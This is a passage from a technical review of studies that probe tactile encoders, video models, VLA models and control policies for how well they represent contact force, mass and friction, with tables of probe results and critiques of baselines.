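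The end-to-end network is a poor reference for the more impressive-looking GelSight Mini results. Its error was 57.2 millinewtons with all the labels and 57.4 with a tenth of them, so something other than a shortage of labels was probably limiting its accuracy. The same images contained enough information for a probe on DINO to reach an error of 20.3. Beating the end-to-end network on this sensor is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents force especially well.

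The flat indenter is the best feature of the test because contact area and force are related differently under a flat surface and a sphere. A probe that read only the area should have failed, so the low errors suggest that the probes used more of the image. However, all the indenters pressed into the same gel, so a probe could still have learned how that particular gel deforms under load.

Higuera and colleagues fitted a separate force probe for each sensor, so they did not test whether a force readout transfers between sensors. They did test transfer with a textile classifier. After being fitted on images from an older GelSight sensor, it identified textiles touched by a DIGIT sensor only 9% of the time, close to chance. The pretrained features helped it adapt, and its accuracy rose to 62% after further training on ten DIGIT examples of each textile.

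The training objective affected which properties were easiest to read. DINO gave the lowest force error on the GelSight Mini, but V-JEPA detected slip better when all the labels were used. V-JEPA's F1 score was 0.82 and DINO's was 0.69, on a measure that combines missed slips and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. V-JEPA also receives four frames and DINO only two, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. MAE was best at recognising textiles, which depends on fine surface texture.

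Force estimation also depended more on encoder size than some other tasks did. With a third of the labels available, replacing DINO's encoder with a smaller one that outputs 384 features instead of 768 raised the force error by 74% on DIGIT and 50% on GelSight Mini. Performance on slip detection and textile recognition changed little unless labels were very scarce. The smaller encoder may have kept the coarse features that distinguish these categories but lost some of the detail needed to measure force.

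Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the frozen features were incomplete or hard to decode. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on the force labels substantially reduced the error for the versions that do not reconstruct pixels, but updating only the last block made little difference.

### Force from a magnetic skin

In a magnetic skin, pressure moves small magnets embedded in a soft layer, and sensors underneath measure the change in the magnetic field. *Self-supervised perception for tactile skin covered dexterous hands* (Sharma, Higuera and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder called Sparsh-skin on such readings. The robot hand had 368 sensors across its fingers and palm, each measuring the field in three directions. The encoder receives a tenth of a second of readings along with the position of every sensor. It was pretrained without labels on about four hours of readings, recorded while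 the hand squeezed, rotated and slid 14 household objects and toys.

To collect force labels, a robot pressed hemispherical and flat indenters onto the palm with 0.25 to 5 N at random positions, including gaps between the magnetic sensors. Each magnetic sensor gave one normal and two sideways values, like the components of a force, but averaging the normal values over a pad did not give the force that the calibrated sensor measured. The probe on Sparsh-skin followed the measured force correctly. A press between two magnets probably moves them differently from a press directly above one, so a model has to take the position of the press into account.

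The system therefore corrected for position somewhere between the raw readings and the probe's output, but the experiment does not show how much of this correction the encoder had learned. An attentive probe has access to the features of every sensor and could learn much of the correction from the force labels. Fitting a linear readout to all the raw readings, or an attentive probe to an untrained encoder, would help separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's, but Sharma and colleagues report neither test.

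The end-to-end network is also a weak reference for how much force can be recovered, because when trained on a third of the labels it overfitted and gave essentially random predictions of normal force on new presses. Sparsh-skin with a frozen encoder lost little accuracy when the labels were cut to between 3.3% and 10% of the full set. A fine-tuned version trained on about 100 labelled samples reached an error of 0.35 N in the normal direction, or 7% of the largest force tested. The fine-tuned result shows that pretraining makes force quick to learn. It does not show that force could already be read from the frozen features, because fine-tuning changes the encoder.

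Sideways force was harder to read. The predictions followed its rise and fall but were less accurate than those for normal force.

As with touch images, the best training objective depended on the quantity being estimated. A version trained to reconstruct masked readings was worse at estimating force, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that reconstruction may not suit noisy magnetic signals. But with a third of the labels, the same version was the best at tracking how an object moved under the hand. The researchers attribute this to the direct link between the object's movement and the displacement of the magnets.

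A readout of the encoder's features could also tell the 14 training objects apart with about 95% accuracy, and a two-dimensional map of the features showed a separate cluster for each object. A flexible force probe fitted to such features could learn a different force scale for each object and still score well on new presses of the same objects. The palm test does not address this possibility, because it used indenters instead of household objects.

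### After training on actions

A touch encoder inside a policy is trained only to improve the robot's actions, unlike one trained to predict touch. In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on about 3,000 hours of human and robot manipulation recorded with 21 kinds of touch sensor. Separate encoders convert the sensors' readings into a common format, and a shared network processes them. The part of the policy that generates actions uses the network's output along with camera images and the instruction.

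For sensors that produce images, the shared part of the encoder started from T3, an earlier touch model pretrained on masked images and labelled tasks. Yuan and colleagues compared probes on the frozen features before and after policy training. The F1 score for slip rose from 0.725 to 0.780 or 0.786, depending on which part of the encoder they probed. They also report that probes recover quantitative information about force, but in the main text they claim that policy training improved the results only for slip.

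The gain in the slip score fits the idea that policy training favours quantities that matter for action. A robot that detects slip can tighten its grip, and many combinations of grip force and load call for the same response. The result does not show that policy training created the slip feature, because slip could already be read from T3 with a score of 0.725. T3 had also been through its own training, so it cannot serve as an untrained baseline.

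Pretraining with touch helped the robot. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues pretrained another version of the model on the same data without touch, then added the touch components when they fine-tuned it for each task. On two insertion tasks with a sensor absent from pretraining, the version pretrained with touch had a success rate 37.5 percentage points higher. Part of the touch encoder was new for this sensor and learned from the task's demonstrations, so whatever transferred from pretraining was in the shared layers. The comparison used 20 trials per task and cannot show whether the benefit came from information about force, slip, contact location or the timing of contact.

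Some tasks need little touch. In simulation, a policy without touch input lifted a bottle in 97% of trials and a can in 72%, so high success on these tasks is not evidence that a policy with touch sensors relies on force. Steady pressure matters more in wiping and page-turning, which were tested on real robots. There, the policy without touch sometimes failed to keep its pressing force constant, while FTP-1 moved more smoothly.

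### One encoder for several kinds of sensor

A model that represents force itself, rather than the output of one device, should be able to use the same representation for sensors that work on different principles. Of the models here, LingBot-Touch (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*) comes closest to this. It was trained on about 5,000 hours of recordings from sensors that measure electrical resistance, measure magnetic fields or use cameras. About two thirds of the data come from people wearing touch-sensing gloves and the rest from human-controlled robot hands. None of the recordings has labels for force or contact location.

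The model maps the measurement points of all the sensors onto a standard fingertip, so that readings from the centres of different fingertips have similar positions. It also divides each reading by the sensor's measurement range. During training, it receives part of a recording and predicts the features that a slowly updated copy of its encoder computes from the whole recording.

Han and colleagues report that they could read contact force, location, extent and short-term dynamics from the frozen features on two robot hands. One hand has camera-based sensors that were in the training data. The other has a type of magnetic sensor that was not in the training data, although other magnetic sensors were. On the second hand, LingBot-Touch outperformed FTP-1 on all five probing tasks, even though FTP-1 had an adapter fitted to the new sensor.

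This shows that an encoder can produce useful features for a new sensor without retraining. To show that it represents force the same way for both sensors, a researcher would need to fit the force readout on data from one sensor and apply it unchanged to the other. Even that test would be complicated by the rescaled readings. If one sensor has a range of 10 N and the other 20 N, a reading of half the full range means 5 N on the first and 10 N on the second, so a shared readout would need to account for each sensor's range.

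The training objective also mattered. Most measurement points on a hand register nothing most of the time, so a model that reconstructs the signal can lower its loss largely by predicting values near zero. Han and colleagues found that predicting features worked much better than reconstructing signals. One reconstruction method, a variational autoencoder, performed worse as the training data grew. This fits the argument that training favors encoding a quantity only as far as doing so reduces the total error.

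### How much comes from the input

All these models receive readings that depend strongly on contact force, so a high probe score may mean only that the encoder has not discarded the information. Higuera and colleagues trained decoders that could redraw the original touch images from the Sparsh encoder's features, which is direct evidence that the features retain much of the input. A flexible probe should therefore be able to find force in them too.

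The studies do contain comparisons that isolate some of the effects of training:

| Model | Comparison | What a difference would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsh | The same network trained end to end on force labels | The benefit of pretraining for a given number of labels |
| Sparsh | Five training objectives with the same kind of probe | The effect of the objective on how readable force is |
| Sparsh-skin | The average of the raw normal readings | Whether a simple sum of the inputs already gives the force |
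| FTP-1 | The encoder before and after policy training | The effect of policy training |
| LingBot-Touch | Between 1,000 and 5,000 hours of pretraining | The effect of additional data |

The last comparison is evidence against the encoder merely passing its input forward. Han and colleagues report that their Small model improved steadily with more pretraining on every probing task and both hands, so the amount of training data must affect how easily a probe can read contact properties. The differences between objectives in Sparsh support the same conclusion. On the GelSight Mini, the force error went from 20 to 37 millinewtons when the objective changed.

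The Sparsh and Sparsh-skin papers report no probe on a frozen, untrained encoder and no control task, so it is unclear how much of their force scores comes from pretraining. They also use attentive probes, which leaves open whether a linear readout could recover force. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that self-supervised touch encoders preserve force well and often make force easier to learn from few labels.

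Comparing how well policies perform with each input gives a rough check on whether learned features are more useful than raw readings. When Han and colleagues added the frozen LingBot-Touch encoder to four existing policies, success rates on 26 real-world tasks rose by 14 to 26 percentage points. Giving the same policies the raw touch signals produced at most about half that gain. The encoder evidently made some information easier for the policies to use, but success rates alone do not show whether that information was force.

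One way to avoid the problem is to withhold touch from the model. *Touch-JEPA* (Kweon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reads contact and touch magnitude from a model pretrained only on video of hands. That model cannot simply copy a touch reading to its output. A second way is to probe a touch model for something that no single reading contains.

### Finding a lump by predicting force

In *Toward Artificial Palpation*, Rimon, Shafer and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a task similar to a manual breast exam, in which a doctor presses in several places and infers what lies underneath. A robot pressed a touch sensor into soft objects, and the model received the sequence of sensor positions and force readings. The model compressed this sequence into one vector and used it to predict the force reading at another position. The training loss was the squared error of these predictions and used no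 information about what was inside the object.

Force is both the input and the prediction target in this study, so reading force from the model would prove little. It would be more interesting to read the object's hidden structure, such as the location of a hard lump. A lump changes how strongly the object pushes back at nearby positions, so a model that represents the lump's location can predict the force at positions it has not yet encountered, which lowers its loss.

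After this training, Rimon and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a cross-section of the object from the vector, labelling each pixel as background, soft body or lump. In a two-dimensional simulation, they knew the correct image exactly. For the physical experiment, they made soft breast models with interchangeable inserts that allowed more than 1,150 configurations, and scanned the models with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to obtain the correct images.

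The vector contained information about the lump's position and shape. By comparing the lump sizes in two predicted images, the system could also detect changes about as well as people could. In simulation, pretraining a network on force prediction gave better images than training one to draw them directly from the measurements. The directly trained network serves as a baseline for how well the lump can be recovered without force prediction. The comparison suggests that predicting force organised the measurements in a way that made the lump easier to find.

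The drawing network is much more powerful than a linear probe, and it learned from MRI images what lumps usually look like, so it could supply a plausible shape where the vector contained only a rough size. It could not supply a lump's position in the same way, because the position varied from one object to the next, so at least the position information must have come from the touch measurements. An untrained sequence encoder might also preserve some of that information, and comparing its images with those from the trained encoder would show how much training on force prediction had added.

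## Reading force from models that only see

A touch sensor's reading depends directly on contact force, whereas a camera registers force only through its effects, such as a drawer that starts to move or a sponge that flattens. Tristram and colleagues used a deliberately simple probe to measure how well the features of frozen, pretrained visual models describe such forces, and they knew of no earlier measurement. They could often determine from the features when contact occurred, but hardly ever how strong it was. Other researchers have found higher scores for physical properties whose effects are easy to see in a video.

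### Videos with measured force

The test requires videos with force measured at every moment. *Hoi!* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings of people opening and closing 381 drawers, doors, fridges and similar objects in 38 locations. People operated each object with a bare hand, with a hand wearing a wrist camera, and with two hand-held grippers. One gripper has a force-torque sensor at its wrist, and Tristram and colleagues used only the recordings made with it. They tested two camera views of the same interactions, one from the person's head (the human view) and one from the gripper. They evaluated on six of the locations, with about 130 contact episodes in each view.

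Their other dataset, *RH20T* (2023), contains images, force, sound and robot actions from contact-rich robot manipulation. *Bootstrap Dynamic-Aware 3D Visual Representation for Scalable Robot Learning* (2025) reports that it has more than 110,000 robot sequences. Tristram and colleagues used a subset that covers over 140 tasks, with video from the camera in the robot's hand. The subset had ten times as much training data as Hoi! and almost 80 times as many test clips.

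### The probe and its scores

Each clip lasts 8.5 seconds and has 32 time steps. At each step the probe has to predict the average strength of the measured force, ignoring its direction. The models divide an image into patches and compute a vector of activations *h* for each patch. The probe applies the same linear readout to every patch and keeps the highest result:

predicted force = largest value of (*w·h* + *b*) over all patches

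A fixed rescaling then converts this number to newtons. Taking the maximum over patches lets the probe find the point of contact without anyone marking it. However, the prediction at each step depends on a single patch, so the probe cannot combine cues at the handle and the hinge unless the model has already combined them in one patch's activations.

The researchers fitted a separate probe at each layer they examined and chose the layer on validation scenes. They scored contact detection, tracking and magnitude separately:

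- **Contact detection.** A step counts as contact if the measured force is at least 2 N. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contact step gets a higher predicted force than a randomly chosen step without contact. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Tracking.** The correlation *r* between predicted and measured force within each contact episode, averaged over episodes. It ignores errors in scale and offset.
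- **Magnitude.** R² over all steps in contact episodes. It is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the mean contact force.

### Contact without magnitude

Tristram and colleagues count 13 models, or 16 trained networks including all the variants in their main results. They tested ten of these on RH20T. The table shows a selection, and its Hoi! results use the gripper view. The last row is a baseline that receives no video.

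| Model | Hoi! *r* | Hoi! R² | RH20T *r* | RH20T R² | RH20T contact AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video encoder) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.755 |
| VideoMAEv2 (video encoder) | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.759 |
| DreamZero (video and actions) | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.720 |
| DINOv3 (image encoder) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.748 |
| Wan 2.1 14B (video generator) | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.756 |
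| π0 (VLA model) | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.742 |
| Task prior (no video) | – | – | 0.02 | −0.21 | 0.678 |

No model explained more than 17% of the variance in contact force, and an R² of 0.17 reduces the root-mean-square error by only 9% compared with always guessing the mean. In the human view of Hoi!, every model had a negative R². Nearly all the probes predicted too narrow a range of forces. On the strongest tenth of forces in Hoi!, even the best probes were off by about 6 N.

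Contact detection looks much better on Hoi!, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.92 in the gripper view. Encoders that process single images scored highest, probably because a picture of a gripper closed around a handle is often enough to show contact.

On RH20T, a model that recognised only the task could achieve most of the improvement over guessing in detection. The task prior receives the task's name and outputs the average force recorded for that task in training, in some versions as a function of time. It reaches an AUROC of 0.678 without any video. The ten models reach between 0.714 and 0.759, so video adds at most 0.08. Task recognition does not explain the tracking scores, since the prior's correlation within episodes is only 0.02.

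A probe that only detects when contact starts and ends still gets a positive tracking correlation, because each contact episode includes half a second before and after the contact. When Tristram and colleagues counted only the steps with a force of at least 2 N, DINOv3's correlation in the Hoi! gripper view fell from 0.41 to 0.13 and V-JEPA's from 0.53 to 0.27. DreamZero then had the highest correlation, 0.33. The video models evidently track some of the changes in force during contact, while the score of DINOv3, an image encoder, came mostly from contact starting and stopping.

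The RH20T averages also combine different results for weak and strong contacts. In almost half of the episodes, force peaks below 5 N, and no model's correlation exceeds 0.04 on these. In episodes where force peaks above 20 N, V-JEPA and Wan 14B reach 0.48, but the image encoders and VLA models reach at most 0.16.

Changes to the probe recovered little additional information about force magnitude. Rescaling each probe's output to fit the evaluation data as well as possible, which gives an upper limit on what better calibration could achieve, raised the best R² to only 0.19 on Hoi! and 0.14 on RH20T. Other training losses did not help. An attentive probe with about 4.3 million parameters raised V-JEPA's R² in the human view from −0.14 to 0.07, but the other image and video encoders tested stayed below zero.

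### Why V-JEPA might lead

V-JEPA 2.1 is the only model whose R² on Hoi! is more than two standard errors above zero. Size does not explain its lead, since V-JEPA 2.1 has about one billion parameters and Wan's larger version has 14 billion. Video input alone does not explain it either, because VideoMAEv2 receives the same video and tracks force almost as well but does not recover the force's magnitude.

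Tristram and colleagues hypothesise that predicting features instead of pixels favours a representation that combines appearance and motion, which makes hidden quantities such as force easier to read from V-JEPA. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because V-JEPA also processes all 64 frames of a clip together, while VideoMAEv2 processes them in groups of 16. LeVJEPA, another encoder trained on features, learns to give consistent features to different views of a video. It had a negative R² in both Hoi! views, so training on features is apparently not enough by itself.

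V-JEPA's lead in predicting force magnitude on RH20T is also smaller than it first appears. After the rescaling check, its R² was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for DreamZero and Wan 14B and 0.12 for VideoMAEv2. Much of the original gap arose because the other probes underestimated contact force by a constant amount.

### Policies and robot training

VLA models were the weakest group. OpenVLA's correlation was 0.15 in the Hoi! gripper view, and GR00T's was 0.03 on RH20T. Tristram and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, training on demonstrations may never require a network to represent force, because it can imitate a motion without representing the force behind it. Second, the vision encoders in these models were trained to match images with text, which may favour recognising objects over detecting subtle signs of contact.

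Measurements at different depths fit the second explanation. The vision encoder's output features already have correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18, compared with about 0.35 in the later layers of DINOv3. The correlations rise somewhat in the first half of the language model, but in several models they fall back in the later layers. The test may also disadvantage these models. GR00T received no information about the robot's joints, which can reveal a load when an arm lags behind its commanded position.

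Robot training did not reliably make force easier to read. The study includes four robot-trained networks along with the base model for each. In the Hoi! gripper view, training on DROID, a dataset of remotely controlled robot manipulation, took the correlation from 0.36 to 0.34 for Cosmos3-Edge and from 0.42 to 0.38 for Cosmos3-Nano. GR00T's correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.33 for the vision-language model it builds on. All three differences are within about one standard error.

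The fourth comparison, between DreamZero and Wan 14B, gave a mixed result. DreamZero tracked force better in the Hoi! gripper view (a correlation of 0.46 against Wan's 0.35), but not on RH20T (0.15 against 0.18). Its predictions covered more of the measured force range on both datasets. Tristram and colleagues speculate that predicting video and actions together makes the video features carry whatever determines the next action, including how forceful an interaction is. They also note that DreamZero processes video in chunks and can't see later ones, while Wan uses the whole clip at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robot training.

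### Adding force labels

To test whether force labels would help, Tristram and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA on RH20T with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. They then read force from its last layer. The correlation on RH20T rose from 0.19 to 0.33 and R² from 0.10 to 0.23.

They next applied the RH20T readout to the Hoi! dataset without retraining. In the gripper view, the correlation between predicted and measured force was 0.21 with the fine-tuned encoder but only 0.03 with the frozen one. R² was strongly negative for both. The timing of force therefore transferred to some extent, but its magnitude did not, because the readout kept the force scale of RH20T, which used a different robot and sensor.

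Fitting a new readout on Hoi! removed the mismatch in scale. The fine-tuned last layer then reached a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the frozen one, but the gain in R² was within its standard error. A probe on the frozen network's best layer had already reached 0.53. On Hoi!, fine-tuning may have mostly made the last layer carry force information that was already readable in an earlier layer. This cannot fully explain the improvement on RH20T, where no layer chosen from the frozen network scored above 0.20. Results in the human view did not change.

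Force scales can also fail to transfer for models that receive touch. The Hoi! gripper carries two DIGIT sensors, and Engelbracht and colleagues applied the Sparsh force readouts to their images. The RMSE was about 4 N, compared with errors in the millinewton range on Sparsh's original benchmark. They attribute the larger error mainly to contact shapes and loads that were absent from the readouts' training data. They also had to combine the forces on two sensors, so the errors are not strictly comparable.

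General-purpose multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, were no more reliable without labels. Tristram and colleagues showed four of them 16 frames from each human-view episode and asked for the peak force. As a baseline, always answering with the median peak from the training data gives a mean error of 6.7 N. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower mean error, 5.7 N, but its answers hardly correlated with the measured peaks (0.09). GPT-6 Astra ranked the episodes by peak force more accurately, with a correlation of 0.46, but it overestimated nearly every peak and had a mean error of 11.2 N.

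### Predicting a slide without separating mass from friction

V-JEPA does far better when the effects of a hidden property are visible. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) simulated a puck striking a box whose appearance gives no clue to its mass or friction. A frozen encoder receives two complete clips of the box being struck at known speeds, then a third clip that stops at the moment of contact. A linear readout uses the encoder's features and the speed of the third strike to predict how far the box will slide.

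As a control, the researchers replaced the two complete clips with clips of another box. The clips then no longer helped any encoder, so the readout must have used evidence about the particular box.

They ran the test with a fixed camera and an empty table, then again with the camera position, lighting, floor colour and surrounding objects changed in every clip. They also tried raw pixels, differences between frames, and a vision transformer (ViT) with random weights. For the varied scene, they used the readout to choose a strike speed that would send the box a given distance, then measured how far the box stopped from the target.

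| Features | R², fixed scene | R², varied scene | Median miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 (image encoder) | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained ViT | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |
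| Strike speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 mm |

In the fixed scene, the test cannot distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one, because the box's final position corresponds to a fixed set of pixels and almost any transformation of the image preserves that information. The test separates the encoders only in the varied scene, where V-JEPA 2 scores highest. Simple frame differences also score well, so a high score need not require much learning, although Mehta and Baviskar suspect that larger camera changes would weaken this baseline.

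A network can predict the slide without separate values for mass and friction. In a textbook version of the collision, the box leaves at a speed proportional to the puck's speed *V*, and friction stops it after a distance proportional to the square of that speed. The slide is therefore *cV*², where the single number *c* combines mass and friction. A light box on a rough surface can have the same *c* as a heavy box on a smooth one. Once the network has estimated *c* from the first two slides, it can predict the third.

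An erasure test gives some support to this reading. Mehta and Baviskar removed every direction in the features from which a linear probe could recover mass, then refitted the slide readout. In the varied scene, R² for V-JEPA 2 fell by 0.333 but stayed well above the score obtained without the two complete clips. The image encoders fell to about that score in the varied scene, but no encoder did in the fixed scene. They conclude that the readout depends on how far the box slid earlier, not on identified values of mass and friction.

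The effect of erasure also depended on the scene. In the fixed scene, mass could be read from raw pixels with an R² of 0.983, but erasing it lowered the slide prediction score by only 0.001, because the box's position was available in many frames. In the varied scene, the same procedure lowered the score by 0.350.

Probe scores also varied with how the features were given to the probe. When Mehta and Baviskar joined the features of successive frames instead of averaging them, the untrained ViT's friction score rose from 0.361 to 0.672, but its slide prediction did not change. Tristram and colleagues read force from one patch and one time step, which could have a similar effect on their scores. They do not report a probe on an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much of a modest correlation comes from training.

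### Motion and plausibility in video generators

Video generators also contain more information about visible physics than one might infer from the force scores. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed three diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. Each model works on video compressed by a separate autoencoder. The researchers compressed real videos, ran the generation process backwards towards noise, and recorded the activations along the way.

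The next test was whether linear probes could distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 81% for Wan 1.3B and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2, where chance is 50%. Probes on the autoencoder's output scored 50%, so the generator must have made the distinction linearly readable. On a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models scored only between about 55% and 68%.

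Esmati and colleagues also used simulated videos of a ball in flight. They could read the ball's starting position from all three generators with an R² of at least 0.99, and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99. Both quantities are visible in the ball's motion. The study did not test contact force.

The researchers added noise to one layer at a time to find out which layers affect the generated video. In Wan, noise in early layers changed the probe's plausibility score for the video most, although plausibility was easiest to read from later layers. A layer with a good probe score is therefore not necessarily the one that affects the output most. The measure is limited because it relies on the same kind of probe and because added noise can damage a video in many ways.

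Both studies tested Wan 1.3B, and the results for force inside the model differ from those for plausibility. Tristram and colleagues found that the model's force correlation was highest after the first layer, so later layers added nothing to the force information the autoencoder had preserved. But in V-JEPA, the correlation rose from 0.13 after the first layer to about 0.5 in the middle of the network.

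The two teams ran the generators differently, though. Tristram and colleagues fed them clean video in a single pass, but Esmati and colleagues found the plausibility signal weak near clean data. When Tristram and colleagues added random noise, the force correlation in the later layers of Cosmos3-Edge rose from about 0.2 to 0.35–0.45, but Wan 1.3B and Cosmos-Predict2 showed no consistent change. Nobody has yet tested force with the backward method, so the generators' scores may be somewhat too low.

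### How much force the footage contains

Some of the force the models miss is probably not visible in the images. When a person pushes harder on a drawer that is already closed, the sensor reading changes but the image may hardly change. In one Hoi! recording of a sustained push that reached 19.6 N, no model's prediction exceeded 7 N. The estimate also depends on the camera angle. During a push of 20.9 N, V-JEPA's readout was 18.2 N from the human view and 6.4 N from the gripper view, but in another contact the gripper view gave the better estimate.

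The force labels also include forces that don't contribute to the object's motion. For example, a person holding the gripper can press sideways on a handle while pulling a drawer straight out. Engelbracht and colleagues therefore also scored predictions against only the part of the force along the direction of movement. Tristram and colleagues used the strength of the whole force.

Force is much easier to estimate when something visibly bends. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) estimates force from the gripper's deformation with a mean absolute error of 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate from the gripper's motor current. We can't infer from this result how well a specialised model could estimate force from footage of a rigid gripper opening furniture.

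To judge the low scores, researchers need to know how accurately force can be recovered from the same videos. Engelbracht and colleagues tested ForceSight, a specialised model, on the same six Hoi! locations, and its RMSE was 2.23 N for force along the direction of movement. But ForceSight had not been trained on Hoi!, and it uses a colour and depth image to predict the force an instruction calls for, not the force at each moment of a video. *EgoPhys* (2026) comes closer by training a model on Hoi! video from head-mounted cameras, but the model predicts only the peak contact force for a whole interaction. *EgoPHI* (2026) also uses video from head-mounted cameras, but its task is different because it estimates the contact and force of both hands.

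For some other properties, readouts can be compared with reference methods. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) reads elasticity, viscosity and friction from frozen models, and Tristram and colleagues note that these readouts are less accurate than reference methods that use specific visual cues. So those videos, at least, contained more information about the properties than the readouts recovered.

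The fine-tuned V-JEPA reached an R² of 0.23 for force on RH20T, so at least 23% of the variance in force can be predicted from the video. The best frozen layer reached 0.13. A model trained end to end on the same clips and targets might show that more is predictable. If it reached only about 0.25, the camera would probably be the limit, and frozen V-JEPA would be recovering about half of the available information. If it reached 0.70, most of the visible information about force would be missing from V-JEPA's features or stored in a form that these probes cannot read.

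## What control policies remember about mass and friction

Mehta and Baviskar gave video encoders two recordings of a box sliding and used the encoders' features to predict a third slide. A control policy can produce this kind of evidence by acting, because the result of every action depends on mass, friction and other hidden parameters. Domain randomisation makes these parameters worth inferring when engineers train a policy in simulation. The simulator draws new physical values for each practice run, so a policy that always behaves the same way does badly on many runs.

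### What a policy gains by inferring a hidden parameter

Suppose that a robot lifts objects in a two-fingered pinch. Each finger carries half the weight through friction, so the smallest grip force that holds an object is *mg*/(2*μ*), where *m* is the mass, *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *μ* is the friction coefficient. Four kinds of object come up equally often in training:

| Mass | Friction coefficient | Smallest grip force |
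|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | 1.2 | 0.8 N |
| 0.2 kg | 0.4 | 2.5 N |
| 0.6 kg | 1.2 | 2.5 N |
| 0.6 kg | 0.4 | 7.4 N |

A policy that cannot distinguish the objects has to grip all of them with 7.4 N to avoid drops, nine times what the light, rough object needs. If the policy can infer what it is holding from the first moments of the lift, it can adjust its grip. It needs only the ratio of mass to friction, not their separate values, because the required grip depends only on that ratio. The light, slippery object and the heavy, rough one both need 2.5 N, so the policy can treat them as the same.

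The formula for squared error in prediction also applies to actions if the loss from a wrong action is its squared distance from the best one. Knowing the hidden parameter exactly then lowers the expected loss by the variance of the best action, which is about 6 N² for the four grips. The gain therefore depends on how much the best action varies rather than how much the parameter does.

The evidence for the inference often comes from the difference between commanded and actual movement. In Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, the policy outputs target joint angles, and a low-level controller applies a torque of 55 newton-metres for each radian by which a joint misses its target. A joint that comes to rest 0.1 radians short is therefore carrying a load of 5.5 newton-metres. A policy that receives its past commands and joint angles has indirect information about load, even without force sensors.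 This information is approximate because Kumar and colleagues varied the controller's stiffness between 50 and 60 newton-metres per radian during training, so the same shortfall could mean a load of anywhere from 5 to 6 newton-metres.

A policy needs memory to use this evidence. In a recurrent network, the memory is a vector of activations that the network updates at every step from the vector's previous value and the new observation. Engineers can also build a separate module that converts recent history into an adaptation vector, which the policy receives as an extra input.

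### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent policy to turn and flip a cube with a five-fingered hand. They trained it entirely in simulation, using a procedure that kept widening the ranges of the simulated parameters. The policy never received the parameter values.

The team first checked whether the policy adapted during a run. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds per flip. When the researchers erased the policy's memory (its recurrent state) after the 10th and 30th flips, the policy slowed down and then recovered. Its speed therefore depends on something in its memory. That could be the cube's physical properties or its recent motion, and the erasure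 test does not distinguish between them.

Changing the physics mid-run gives more specific evidence. Akkaya and colleagues left the policy's memory intact and redrew all the randomised parameters from the same ranges. The policy slowed down, and it failed more often than after its memory was erased. The new environments were no harder than the old ones, so a policy without memory should have been about as fast as before, on average. They suggest that their policy was still performing actions that suited the old physics.

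They then used a probe to find out which parameters the memory contained. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with two state vectors, the hidden state and the cell state. The researchers added the two vectors and passed the sum through a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. This probe output the probability that a parameter was above its average value. The parameters were cube size, cube mass, gravity and the length of the simulator's time step, and the states came from 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds into a run. The team tested the probe on environments with newly drawn parameter values.

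At the start of a run, the probe did little better than guessing. Its accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80% for some parameters, so the information must have come from handling the cube. Cube size was consistently among these parameters, but accuracy for cube mass stayed between 50% and 60%.

The probe might have scored as well on mass by always giving the same answer. According to the ranges Akkaya and colleagues report, masses were spread evenly from 36 to 158 grams, and the probe had to classify each cube as heavier or lighter than 90.2 grams. About 56% of the cubes were heavier, so a probe that always answered "heavy" would be right about that often.

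Akkaya and colleagues attribute the difference between size and mass to the task, since a larger cube makes turning a face much harder and a heavier one only slightly harder. They support this by comparing the policy with another that turned a solid block to requested orientations. The block policy's memory contained more information about mass. That policy tossed the block around, so it had to avoid using too much force, whereas the Rubik's Cube policy flipped its cube slowly to keep the faces aligned.

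This explanation is plausible, but other differences could also explain the results. Tossing an object makes its mass easier to infer. The block masses also covered a wider range, from 23 to 179 grams, and about 65% were above the dividing value, so always answering "heavy" would score higher too. Size may be easier to infer than mass because the policy receives the positions of the fingertips, and fingertips on opposite faces mark the cube's width. Akkaya and colleagues did not train a recovery reference on the policy's observations to show how much information about mass the policy could have stored.

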